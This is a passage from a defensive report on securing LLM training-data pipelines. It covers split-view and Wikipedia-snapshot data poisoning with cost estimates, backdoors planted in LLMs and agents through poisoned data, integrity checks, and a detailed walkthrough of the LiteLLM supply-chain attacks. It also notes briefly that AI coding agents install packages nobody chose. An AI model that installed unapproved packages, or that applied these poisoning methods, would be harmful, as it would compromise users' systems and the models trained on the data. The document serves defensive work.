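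OpenSSF says that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers. Its guide describes a fictional cloud administrator who spends most of the day stopping data scientists from accidentally exposing credentials or overspending. Security training might help, but even an expert couldn't tell from a package's name that its latest release, published an hour earlier, was malicious.

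AI coding agents can make the problem worse by installing packages that no person chose. Real Python warns that an agent may install a malicious package, or one whose name the agent made up and an attacker could have registered. The site advises users to make agents ask before installing anything.

Controls outside the notebook are more dependable. If a firewall blocks PyPI, even an ad hoc install has to come from the company's mirror, where the waiting period still applies. A scanner can check the packages installed on the machine as well as those listed in the repository. OpenSSF also lists NB Defense, a security tool for notebooks.

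The team can also restrict what notebooks can change. OWASP recommends keeping training data in separate areas and notes that some engineers need to read it but not change it. If a notebook has only a temporary, read-only credential, a malicious package could use it to copy the data but not to change it. When a notebook experiment becomes part of the pipeline, the team can rebuild its environment from a reviewed lock file and leave out anything installed by hand.

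These restrictions have to leave room for experiments. A data scientist who has to wait a week for permission to use a common plotting library may be tempted to copy it from a laptop, which would leave no record in the mirror.

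## How LLMOps teams are told to protect the data

If an attacker gets past the defences around a data tool, the team needs to be able to detect changes to the training data and restore the original. The usual advice is to record a fingerprint of the data at every step and keep a copy that the pipeline can't overwrite.

The fullest official version of this advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), non-binding guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Much of what it recommends for web data comes from 2023 research on image datasets.

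### Datasets that list web addresses

Publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. Publishers do this partly because billions of pictures are expensive to store and partly for copyright and privacy reasons. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the publisher has compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content, and calculates what it would cost.

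One cheap way to control an address is to buy its domain name after the registration lapses. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for about $60 a year. That would be 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which has roughly 400 million captioned images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

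To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. Their server returned an error instead of a picture, so they poisoned no data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify the target image 60% of the time.

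Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and the one suspicious case was a speculator showing advertisements. They could inspect only a sample of the domains in LAION-400M, so they might have missed a small attack there.

One proposed defence is for publishers to list a cryptographic hash of each image. The user's software hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. This protection is close to perfect, but it also discards harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would have been left with a third of the original dataset.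 Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of it, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, has a hash field that *DataComp* (2023) labels a "Safeguard for data poisoning". Its users need this safeguard because they have to download every image from its original address, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains.

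The response has been uneven, however. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including the image set for Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Two old collections of celebrity photographs had hashes, one of them only from a later version, but nearly all the scripts people used to download the photographs ignored the hashes.

The same paper describes a second attack that matters more for text. Many language-model developers train on the snapshots of articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes. Each snapshot copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise a page shortly before it is copied. Editors may revert the change within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, without accounting for bans or limits on the number of edits.

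Hashes don't help because the official snapshot itself contains the bad text. The researchers recommended taking pages in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors make corrections. They reported that editors revert about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay is similar to the waiting period for new software packages.

### A hash manifest for the example corpus

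Common Crawl's archives contain the pages themselves, so a team that uses them avoids split-view poisoning. But Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare the archive against. A team can use a matching hash to confirm that it has the same file as everyone else, but not that the pages in it are free of malicious content. NSA suggests trusting only material that appears on many different websites. That may suit captioned images, but it would make little sense for a text corpus, where deduplication removes repeats and most of the value is in pages that appear once.

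From the moment of download, though, the team can create its own record with a hash manifest, which lists each item in the dataset and its hash. SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hashes for the corpus of 100 million pages would take up little space.

| What the team hashes | Number of hashes | Total size |
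|---|---|---|
| Downloaded archive files | 4,200 | 134 kilobytes |
| Extracted text of each page | 100 million | 3.2 gigabytes |
| Each document in the final pool | 3.8 million | 122 megabytes |

The last list adds less than 1% to the pool's 14 gigabytes of text. Each entry should also include the archive file and the position of the page it came from, so that someone can trace a document to its source. The team then hashes each list, signs the hash and stores it where no worker can change it. Otherwise an attacker who could edit a document could also edit its entry.

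If an attacker with a stolen storage key adds a sentence to one document in the finished pool, the document's hash changes and the next check finds the mismatch. If the attacker instead adds 250 new documents, every original still matches its entry in the list of recorded hashes, so the check also has to reject any document that isn't on the list. Token files need their own hashes because training reads these files, not the text.

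Now suppose a compromised copy of Trafilatura adds the sentence while extracting the page. The pipeline first hashes the text after extraction, so it records the hash of the altered version and all later checks pass. The archive file also matches its hash, because the attacker changed the text only during extraction, which neither hash covers.

The choice of hash function also matters. SonoCorpus, a collection of ultrasound images described in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), comes with a manifest of MD5 hashes. MD5 is an older function that still detects accidental damage, but an attacker can create two different files with the same MD5 hash. The attacker could contribute the harmless file and later replace it with the harmful one, and the manifest would still match. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers through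 their training data, recommends using SHA-256 or SHA-512 and keeping a clean master copy for comparison.

Versioning systems such as lakeFS and DVC keep a history of manifests. OWASP recommends versioning to find out when a problem entered the data and to restore an earlier state. It also mentions content-addressable storage, which names each item by its hash, so altered data gets a different name instead of replacing the original. The NSA wants every lasting change to create a new entry in an append-only database, signed by whoever made the change.

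Publishers sometimes have to delete data from a dataset they have already released. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion image links. The nonprofit behind it, LAION (2024), later released a cleaned version. It removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. People who had built their own datasets from the original could compare the two versions and delete the same entries. A team could remove poisoned documents from derived datasets in the same way if it had kept stable identifiers for them.

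### Checking the parser with independent tools

The team can catch text that a parser changed before the first hash by extracting some of the pages again from the raw archives on a clean machine and comparing the results with the stored text. Extraction is deterministic, so the same version of Trafilatura with the same settings should give identical output.

This works only if the second run doesn't repeat the compromise. If a malicious page exploited a flaw in the parser, the rerun needs a patched version. If the release itself was malicious, reinstalling it would reproduce the tampering, so the team needs an earlier release or a different program, such as Resiliparse. The second program also shouldn't share the compromised dependency, because two extractors that rely on a tampered lxml could produce the same wrong output.

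Different extractors often disagree about which parts of a page are main text, so comparing their outputs exactly is useless. A better test is to look for sentences in the stored text that aren't in the raw page, because an extractor should only select text, not add any. This test would detect inserted passages but not deleted ones.

Small differences in formatting can also cause false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), a study of a registry of tools for AI agents, compared descriptions with hashes that another program had stored. That program stripped whitespace before hashing, but the researchers at first did not, so 34 of 781 descriptions wrongly appeared to have changed. At that rate, a rerun of 1.2 million pages would produce about 52,000 false alarms. Both sides of the comparison must clean up the text in the same way.

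The size of the sample matters even more. If 250 of the 100 million pages are altered, the number that made a simple backdoor work in the pretraining experiments, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

| Pages in the sample | Chance of including an altered page |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 22% |
| 277,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 million | 95% |

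People can't read 1.2 million pages, but a program can easily process that many, which is the workload of 12 of the pipeline's 1,000 tasks. The team must still pick the pages individually from across the whole corpus, because if the attacker controlled one worker, all 250 altered pages would be in one task, and rerunning 12 complete tasks would find them only 1.2% of the time.

Sampling the final pool is much more efficient. If all 250 altered documents survived filtering, a sample of 10,000 from the pool's 3.8 million would include at least one about 48% of the time, and a sample of 45,000 would include one about 95% of the time. The team can use the manifest to find the raw page behind each document.

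These figures assume that the check recognises every altered document. A human reader might miss a well-written forgery, and a check that misses half the altered documents needs roughly twice the sample. OWASP also lists statistical methods for finding suspicious examples, such as grouping them by the activity they cause inside a model, but warns that a skilled attacker can make poisoned examples blend in. OWASP suggests first trying the methods on data where the poisoned examples are already known. A team could test its whole pipeline this way by planting harmless altered documents in a test copy and counting how many the checks find.

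### Signed provenance and ML-BOMs

Hashes record the state of the data at certain points, and provenance records how it got from one point to the next. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA record covers the finished product, the system that built it, the instructions and settings, and the dependencies. A related framework, in-toto, provides a format for signed statements about individual steps, and Sigstore provides tools for signing and checking them. OpenSSF wants to extend SLSA and Sigstore from software to machine learning, and *Sentry* (2025) describes a similar proposal from Google.

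In the example pipeline, the record for one extraction task would contain the hashes of its four or so archive files, the hash of the text it produced, the container digest, and the settings. The filtering step would check the record's signature and reject any input whose hash didn't match the one in the record. This would prevent an attacker from changing the text between the two steps.

A valid signature would not show that the data was extracted without tampering, for the same reason that GitHub's "Verified" badge didn't make elementary-data safe. But once the team learns that a release was malicious, it can search the record for every file that release produced.

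The process that signs the record should be separate from the tool the record describes, because a compromised tool could otherwise write a false one. This separation is difficult in DataTrove, where reading, extraction and writing can all run in one Python process. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a stronger arrangement for machine-learning pipelines. Its prototype, tried on two pipelines, combines signed records with trusted hardware, which isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, and transparency logs, which make later changes to the records detectable.

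A record also has to include every input. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) ties each signed check to the hashes of the data it examined, so a team can reuse the result as long as the inputs stay the same. It warns that software projects often declare their dependencies incorrectly, and cites a study that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. If a filtering step failed to list its fastText model as an input, someone could replace the model and the old approval would still appear valid.

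A machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, can list a finished model's datasets, tokenizer, training details and software in one place. CycloneDX, also the international standard ECMA-424, has supported models as components since version 1.5. With accurate ML-BOMs, a team that discovers a poisoned dataset can quickly find every model trained on it.

Some of the information in an ML-BOM may be guesswork. The tool kBs-aibom generates ML-BOMs from running systems, including training jobs, and marks each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* cautions against treating any such document as proof that a system is safe.

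OWASP warns that a bill of materials blocks nothing by itself, and this applies to data as much as to software, as with the neglected hashes for the celebrity photographs. An ML-BOM has an effect only if a person or program uses it. For example, a training launcher can hash the dataset and start training only if an approved ML-BOM lists the same value. It should also block training when the ML-BOM is missing or the check can't be completed, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting a file. An ML-BOM can also be used in a scheduled review or a search after an incident.

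### Separate areas and change logs

OWASP recommends dividing data into areas with different access rights, including separate areas for outside data, data engineering and training. Guidance from agencies in eight countries now adds quarantining and testing AI data, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* explains that organisations should do this before moving outside data into their internal systems.

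For the example corpus, the downloader could write only to the raw area. The extraction workers could read that area and write only to the next one. Later steps would follow the same pattern, and the training machines would have read-only access to the finished tokens. A good general rule is that no step can change its own input or anything a later step has approved. Someone who stole the extraction credentials then couldn't edit the finished pool, and the raw pages would remain intact for a rebuild.

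The separation doesn't stop altered text from moving through the normal process. OWASP similarly says that distorting data to disable backdoor triggers is useless if the attacker can edit the data afterwards. It suggests applying such defences as late as possible, inside a trusted training area.

Logs can show which account changed a file and when. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work recommending strict access control with full logging. OWASP gives changes outside office hours as an example of suspicious activity. Many data pipelines run all night, though, so a write from an unfamiliar machine is probably a better warning sign. Some storage services record individual writes only if the customer turns this on, so a team should check the setting before it needs the logs.

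Logs are most useful for detecting the use of stolen credentials. They help less when a compromised extractor changes the text, because they show only the usual writer saving its usual files on schedule. An attacker who can forge identity tokens, as the agents at Hugging Face could, may also make a change appear to come from the legitimate owner.

NSA advises that a slow decline in a model's accuracy usually means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt decline more likely means an attack. Monitoring accuracy could help teams detect crude sabotage, but the backdoored models in the pretraining experiments performed normally until the trigger appeared.

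### Recovery after a compromise

NSA's one firm instruction is to stop the training run and audit the whole database for changes if the database fails its certificate check at the start of the run. If a data tool is compromised, the team has to work out more of the response itself.

The team first needs to establish the exposure window, the period in which the attacker could have changed data. For a tampered release, the window starts when the first of the team's machines installed it and ends only when the team has removed the last copy and revoked every credential the malware could have read. Version 0.23.3 of elementary-data was on PyPI for less than twelve hours, but a container built that night could have run for weeks. The window for an unpatched flaw is usually much longer because it starts when the team first installed a vulnerable version. If the team can't use logs to narrow that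 window, it may cover years of work.

The team shouldn't wait to learn exactly what happened before revoking credentials. It should stop the affected jobs, save the logs and replace all the keys that the machines running those jobs could reach, including keys they could request from a secrets manager. Hugging Face replaced keys even for clusters the intruders hadn't entered.

The team next has to list every dataset written with the exposed tools or credentials during the window. It should use both storage logs and provenance records, because each can miss changes that the other includes. The list must also include everything made from those datasets, such as filtered subsets, token files and copies given to other teams.

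If a dataset existed before the window, the team can compare it with its earlier manifest and restore any files that differ. A dataset created during the window has no clean manifest, so the team has to rebuild it from the raw pages with clean tools. If the attacker could also write to the raw area, the team should first compare the raw pages with fresh copies from Common Crawl. A full rebuild gives much better evidence than a sample because it covers all 100 million pages.

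Labels and synthetic text are harder to recover. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and two people may label the same example differently, so a mismatch between the stored version and a redone one is weak evidence of tampering. If there is no clean copy from before the window, the safest choice is to discard the material and make it again.

Finally, the team has to decide whether to retrain its models.

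| What the team finds | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The training data matches a clean rebuild | Keep the model |
| Altered data that no model has used | Replace the data and continue |
| Altered data in a model's training set | Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model saw that data |
| No way to compare or rebuild the data | Retrain on other data if the model does sensitive work; otherwise restrict its use and keep testing it |

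A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Going back to one instead of retraining from scratch can save a lot of computing time, but the team needs a trustworthy record of the order in which the training data was used. If altered documents are scattered throughout the corpus, even an early checkpoint may have been trained on some of them.

OWASP describes alternatives to retraining that take less computation. One is to fine-tune the model on clean data. Another, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor. The model is then trained on the task again. This can work with as little as 0.1% of the original data. It was about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, though recognising digits is a far smaller task than what an LLM does.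 In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor in an LLM agent survived several stages of training on clean data, so a team shouldn't assume that fine-tuning has removed one.

OWASP and NSA also suggest adding clean data before training to dilute a small amount of poisoned data, but in the poisoning experiments this was unreliable and sometimes backfired. A team that can identify the altered documents should remove them instead.

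## How well the controls have worked in practice

LiteLLM's published accounts of two attacks, and of the changes it made between them, are an unusually detailed record of these controls in use. After the first attack, in March 2026, the company rebuilt its release process around several measures that OWASP and OpenSSF recommend. On 21 October, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

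This is one company's experience, and most of the evidence comes from LiteLLM itself or from firms that sell security products. Published cases also lean towards failure, because when a control stops an attack there is often nothing to investigate. Nobody can therefore tell from incident reports how often the controls succeed.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

The March attackers used a compromised scanner to steal long-lived publishing keys from LiteLLM's build system, then uploaded two malicious packages directly to PyPI. Three days later, Dholakia and Jaff published a plan to prevent this kind of attack. Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing would each run in a separate environment, so a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing keys. Short-lived credentials would replace the stored ones. The company would pin its build tools by hash, wait before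 adopting new versions, and sign its releases so that users could tell a genuine one from a file uploaded with stolen credentials.

LiteLLM made many of these changes quickly. Its new release system published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, six days after the attack. Dholakia reports in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the system kept testing and publishing in separate code repositories. It used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from one named automated workflow and the project stores no publishing key. It also signed container images with Cosign, a tool from the Sigstore project, and locked its Docker release tags so that nobody could later point them at a different image. LiteLLM still planned to add SLSA build records and similar protection for tags on GitHub's container registry.

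Isolating the build stages took longer. Dholakia and Jaffer wrote in *April Townhall Updates* that the company had begun moving them into separate environments. They also wanted to rely less on "any single credential or release path", and that reliance turned out to be the most important weakness in October.

Work on LiteLLM's own code continued through the summer. The company started paying outsiders who reported flaws, and one report exposed a serious weakness in how the proxy server checked access keys. In August the company reported 79 security fixes in a month, 23 of which concerned credentials and other sensitive information. It also announced a new director of security (Dholakia and Jaffer, *August Townhall Updates*).

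### How the October attack worked

The attack began outside the release process, in the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI coding agents. Dholakia and Jaffer called the platform the company's "biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*. Wang describes it as an experimental project in the root-cause post of 23 October.

The platform needed a GitHub token because its agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. It held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although one limited to proposing changes would have been enough.

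On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to a public repository that contained the master key to a running copy of the platform. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit hid the file, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it.

The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when the attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's token. GitHub normally requires an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change. It did not do so here because it treats a token from its command-line tool as having already passed two-factor authentication. The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges by adding code to branches of internal repositories to make the build system send out its secrets.

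The releaser repository holds the instructions for building and publishing LiteLLM. To publish malware, the attacker had to make it fetch the package from a repository the attacker controlled. The releaser's strict approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules and then pushed the change.

The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office has to approve it. That same week, the company had temporarily relaxed this rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another, because it wanted to publish releases and backported fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

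The relaxed rule may have been a side effect of another security measure. LiteLLM's engineers spent most of October adapting the private fix for its proxy server to older versions, which would fit Wang's mention of backports, though Wang doesn't name that fix as the reason. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device check anyway, but using two engineers' tokens was less conspicuous in the logs.

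### Why the March changes did not prevent it

According to the root-cause post, the owner's token gave access to every repository and could override the approval rules, so an attacker who had it could defeat the controls one after another. The controls therefore seem not to have been independent, although LiteLLM said on the day of the attack that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls".

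| Control added after March | Effect on the March method | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated build steps | Keep a compromised scanner away from publishing keys | The attacker came in through the agent platform |
| Trusted Publishing | Leaves no PyPI key to steal | The attacker controlled the workflow that PyPI trusted |
| Separate release repository | Keeps test code away from release credentials | Its approval rules held until the owner's token switched them off |
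| Signed container images | Expose an image uploaded with stolen registry credentials | The genuine pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Fixed release tags | Stop anyone replacing an old version | The attacker published a new version |

Most of these controls would have worked against a repeat of the March attack. They were designed for an attacker who steals a publishing key and bypasses the official pipeline, but the October attacker took over the pipeline itself. LiteLLM's maintainers could have foreseen this, because in April an attacker had made elementary-data's own release system publish malware.

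The two most damaging mistakes were failing to revoke an exposed key and giving a token far more access than it needed. Standard guidance already covers both. LiteLLM had followed that guidance for its publishing step but not for an experimental tool elsewhere in the company, so the October incident is better evidence that the guidance was not fully adopted than that it was wrong. Full adoption is difficult because someone has to find every system that holds a powerful credential, including those that nobody considers part of the release process.

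The 79 fixes made in August were of little use against the attack described in the root-cause post, because it didn't depend on a flaw in LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM reacted more thoroughly the second time, removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation and beginning to revoke every token for every internal system and outside vendor, whether or not it had evidence of theft.

### What a signature proves

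A release system signs a container image by computing the image's hash and using a stored private key to produce a signature for it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the image has not changed since signing and that whoever signed it had control of the private key. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says that verification "identifies who signed the image". A signature doesn't show where the pipeline got the code or whether anyone at the company meant to release it.

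That gap hid the October attack. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language account, reports that the official source code labelled v1.107.0 on GitHub contained no malicious files. The pipeline had built the release from the attacker's repository. A user could have read the official source and verified the image's signature without finding anything wrong, because neither check shows whether the published files were built from that source.

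The signature on the malicious image also remains mathematically valid. LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October and now tells users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. A user verifying an old image therefore has to check when LiteLLM published it as well as whether the signature matches.

Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, and each certificate names the repository, workflow file and branch that produced the release. A user who requires an exact match on these details will reject an image signed by any other workflow. A public log also records each signature, so the company can spot a release it didn't plan. However, the workflow named in the certificate is in the releaser repository, which the attacker altered in October. If someone altered it in the same way again, the certificate would probably still match.

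Comparing the malicious package with its official source would have revealed the attack, because the package contained three extra files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. A team that ran the comparison LiteLLM made after March on every new release would have a check that works even if the release pipeline is compromised.

SLSA build records, which Dholakia had listed as a next step in the spring, could automate part of this. An installer could refuse any release whose record showed an unofficial source. Because the releaser itself was genuine, this would work only if the record showed the repository from which the releaser had fetched the code.

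Users also have to enforce the check. On Kubernetes, Sigstore Policy Controller can block images that lack an accepted signature. An image needs to match only one of the signers listed in a policy, so an old key keeps working until the team removes it from the policy. Google Cloud's built-in check, Binary Authorization, can't read keyless signatures, and AWS has no built-in check for Cosign signatures at deployment. Teams on those services may have to add their own verification step.

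### Who escaped, and why

Pinning protected different groups of users in the two attacks. In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies, but in October the official images were malicious.

| Source | Malicious version or tags | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 1.107.0 | 11:39–13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
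| GitHub's container registry | `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` | 11:46–13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | The same four tags | 11:46–14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

Relying on the name of the `main-stable` tag proved risky. In April, the company had said that its stable releases were meant to have seven days of production testing, but in October the tag pointed to the malicious image about seven minutes after the package appeared on PyPI. Teams that had chosen `main-stable` out of caution were as exposed as those that used `latest`, while teams that had pinned an earlier image by its digest kept running that image. LiteLLM now advises against using `latest` in production and has deprecated the other two moving tags.

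Enterprise customers who got their releases from LiteLLM's private registry were also unaffected, apparently because the attacker had redirected only the public release process. This favours having a separate distribution channel, although someone with the owner's token might have been able to interfere with that channel too.

In a different attack in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python package for Mistral's models. LiteLLM supports those models but avoided the attack because its code contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. The company had made that choice before the attack, and the benefit was recorded only because users needed reassurance. A data team that removes an unneeded package from its workers gets the same protection, but usually can't tell when it has helped.

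Download figures give a rough idea of how many installations were pinned. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version. That version was on PyPI for 103 minutes, so it was downloaded about 480 times a minute. LiteLLM's usual rate in March was about 1,700 downloads a minute. If the usual rate was the same in October, roughly 28% of downloads during those 103 minutes were of the malicious version. The same calculation for March gives 46%, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations automatically took the newest release.

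That could mean more teams had started pinning LiteLLM after the first attack. But this is weak evidence because different organisations made the two counts, traffic varies with the time of day, and LiteLLM's normal download rate may have changed considerably by October. Even the lower figure means many systems installed a release within two hours of publication. As in March, the count doesn't show how many machines were infected.

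Teams that did install it had to delete the malware's files before using pip to install an older version. The malware ran whenever Python started, and pip is a Python program, so using pip first would have run the malware again.

### Detection by outsiders

The March malware was discovered partly by luck, because a bug in it crashed machines. One belonged to an outside developer, McMahon, whose findings spread through online forums within an hour, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

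The quick detection of the October attack on LiteLLM suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. Researchers at the security company Upwind first reported the malicious release, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after it appeared. The first report in March had taken a little over an hour. But these are only two attacks on one very popular package, and a rarely used parser would have fewer people watching it.

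Removal took longer than it needed to. PyPI had frozen the package by 13:23, but the images stayed on Docker Hub for almost another hour because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access. Hugging Face had a similar delay over a weekend in July. Both companies could have shortened their delays by ensuring someone on call had the necessary authority.

Public warnings came too late to prevent most installations. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41 UTC, 18 minutes after PyPI had frozen the release. It could still have helped people about to download the container images, and it told everyone else to replace their credentials.

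Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to. A victim who first heard of the attack from Socket would have had about two and a half hours before then to find the affected machines and revoke their keys. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but five days is a short time to investigate one, and many companies never disclose breaches.

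LiteLLM's own monitoring was less effective than that of outside researchers. The attacker had owner-level access for 11 days and switched off the rules on the most sensitive repository, yet the company became aware of the malicious release only after it was public. The approval rules forced the attacker to use a more visible method, but that helps only if someone sees the log entry and reacts in time. Outside researchers can inspect a published package, but they could not see what was happening inside LiteLLM's repositories between 10 and 21 October.

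For training data, the same difference is a serious problem. According to Park, the malware targeted Hugging Face tokens, cloud credentials and every model-service key stored in a LiteLLM proxy's database. On Linux and macOS, it also installed a backdoor that let the attacker run more code. If the machine prepared a corpus, the attacker could have changed that corpus using either the backdoor or a stolen token with write permission. The only use of stolen credentials that Martin describes is an attempt to run AI models at the victims' expense. But a corpus is usually private, so nobody outside the company could do for an altered dataset what Upwind did for the package.

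### How operators run their own servers

The controls also depend on the people who install the software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Almost 300 of them accepted a default master key or required no login. Changes to LiteLLM's release process would not have protected these servers.

The scan was part of a search for attacks that do more than run up a victim's bill. Wiz's researchers used an AI coding agent to look for places where LiteLLM executed user input. They found that a feature for writing custom safety checks let any logged-in user run code with full control of the server. A separate flaw let an attacker open a session in one part of LiteLLM with an invented token, and the researchers confirmed this flaw on hundreds of servers. If a team used a proxy for synthetic data, an attacker who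 could run code on it could change the text passing through it.

The one-in-ten figure applies only to servers exposed to the internet, whose operators are probably less careful than average. Wiz's scan also didn't measure whether those operators pinned their packages, scanned for flaws or kept a bill of materials. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in alarming results, although another team could repeat a scan like this fairly easily.

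The studies of public code described earlier found loose version requirements and little checking of where models came from, which gives some indication of such habits. Developers may take more care with production pipelines than with code they post on GitHub. LiteLLM was very careful with its release pipeline, but the attacker got in through an experimental project.
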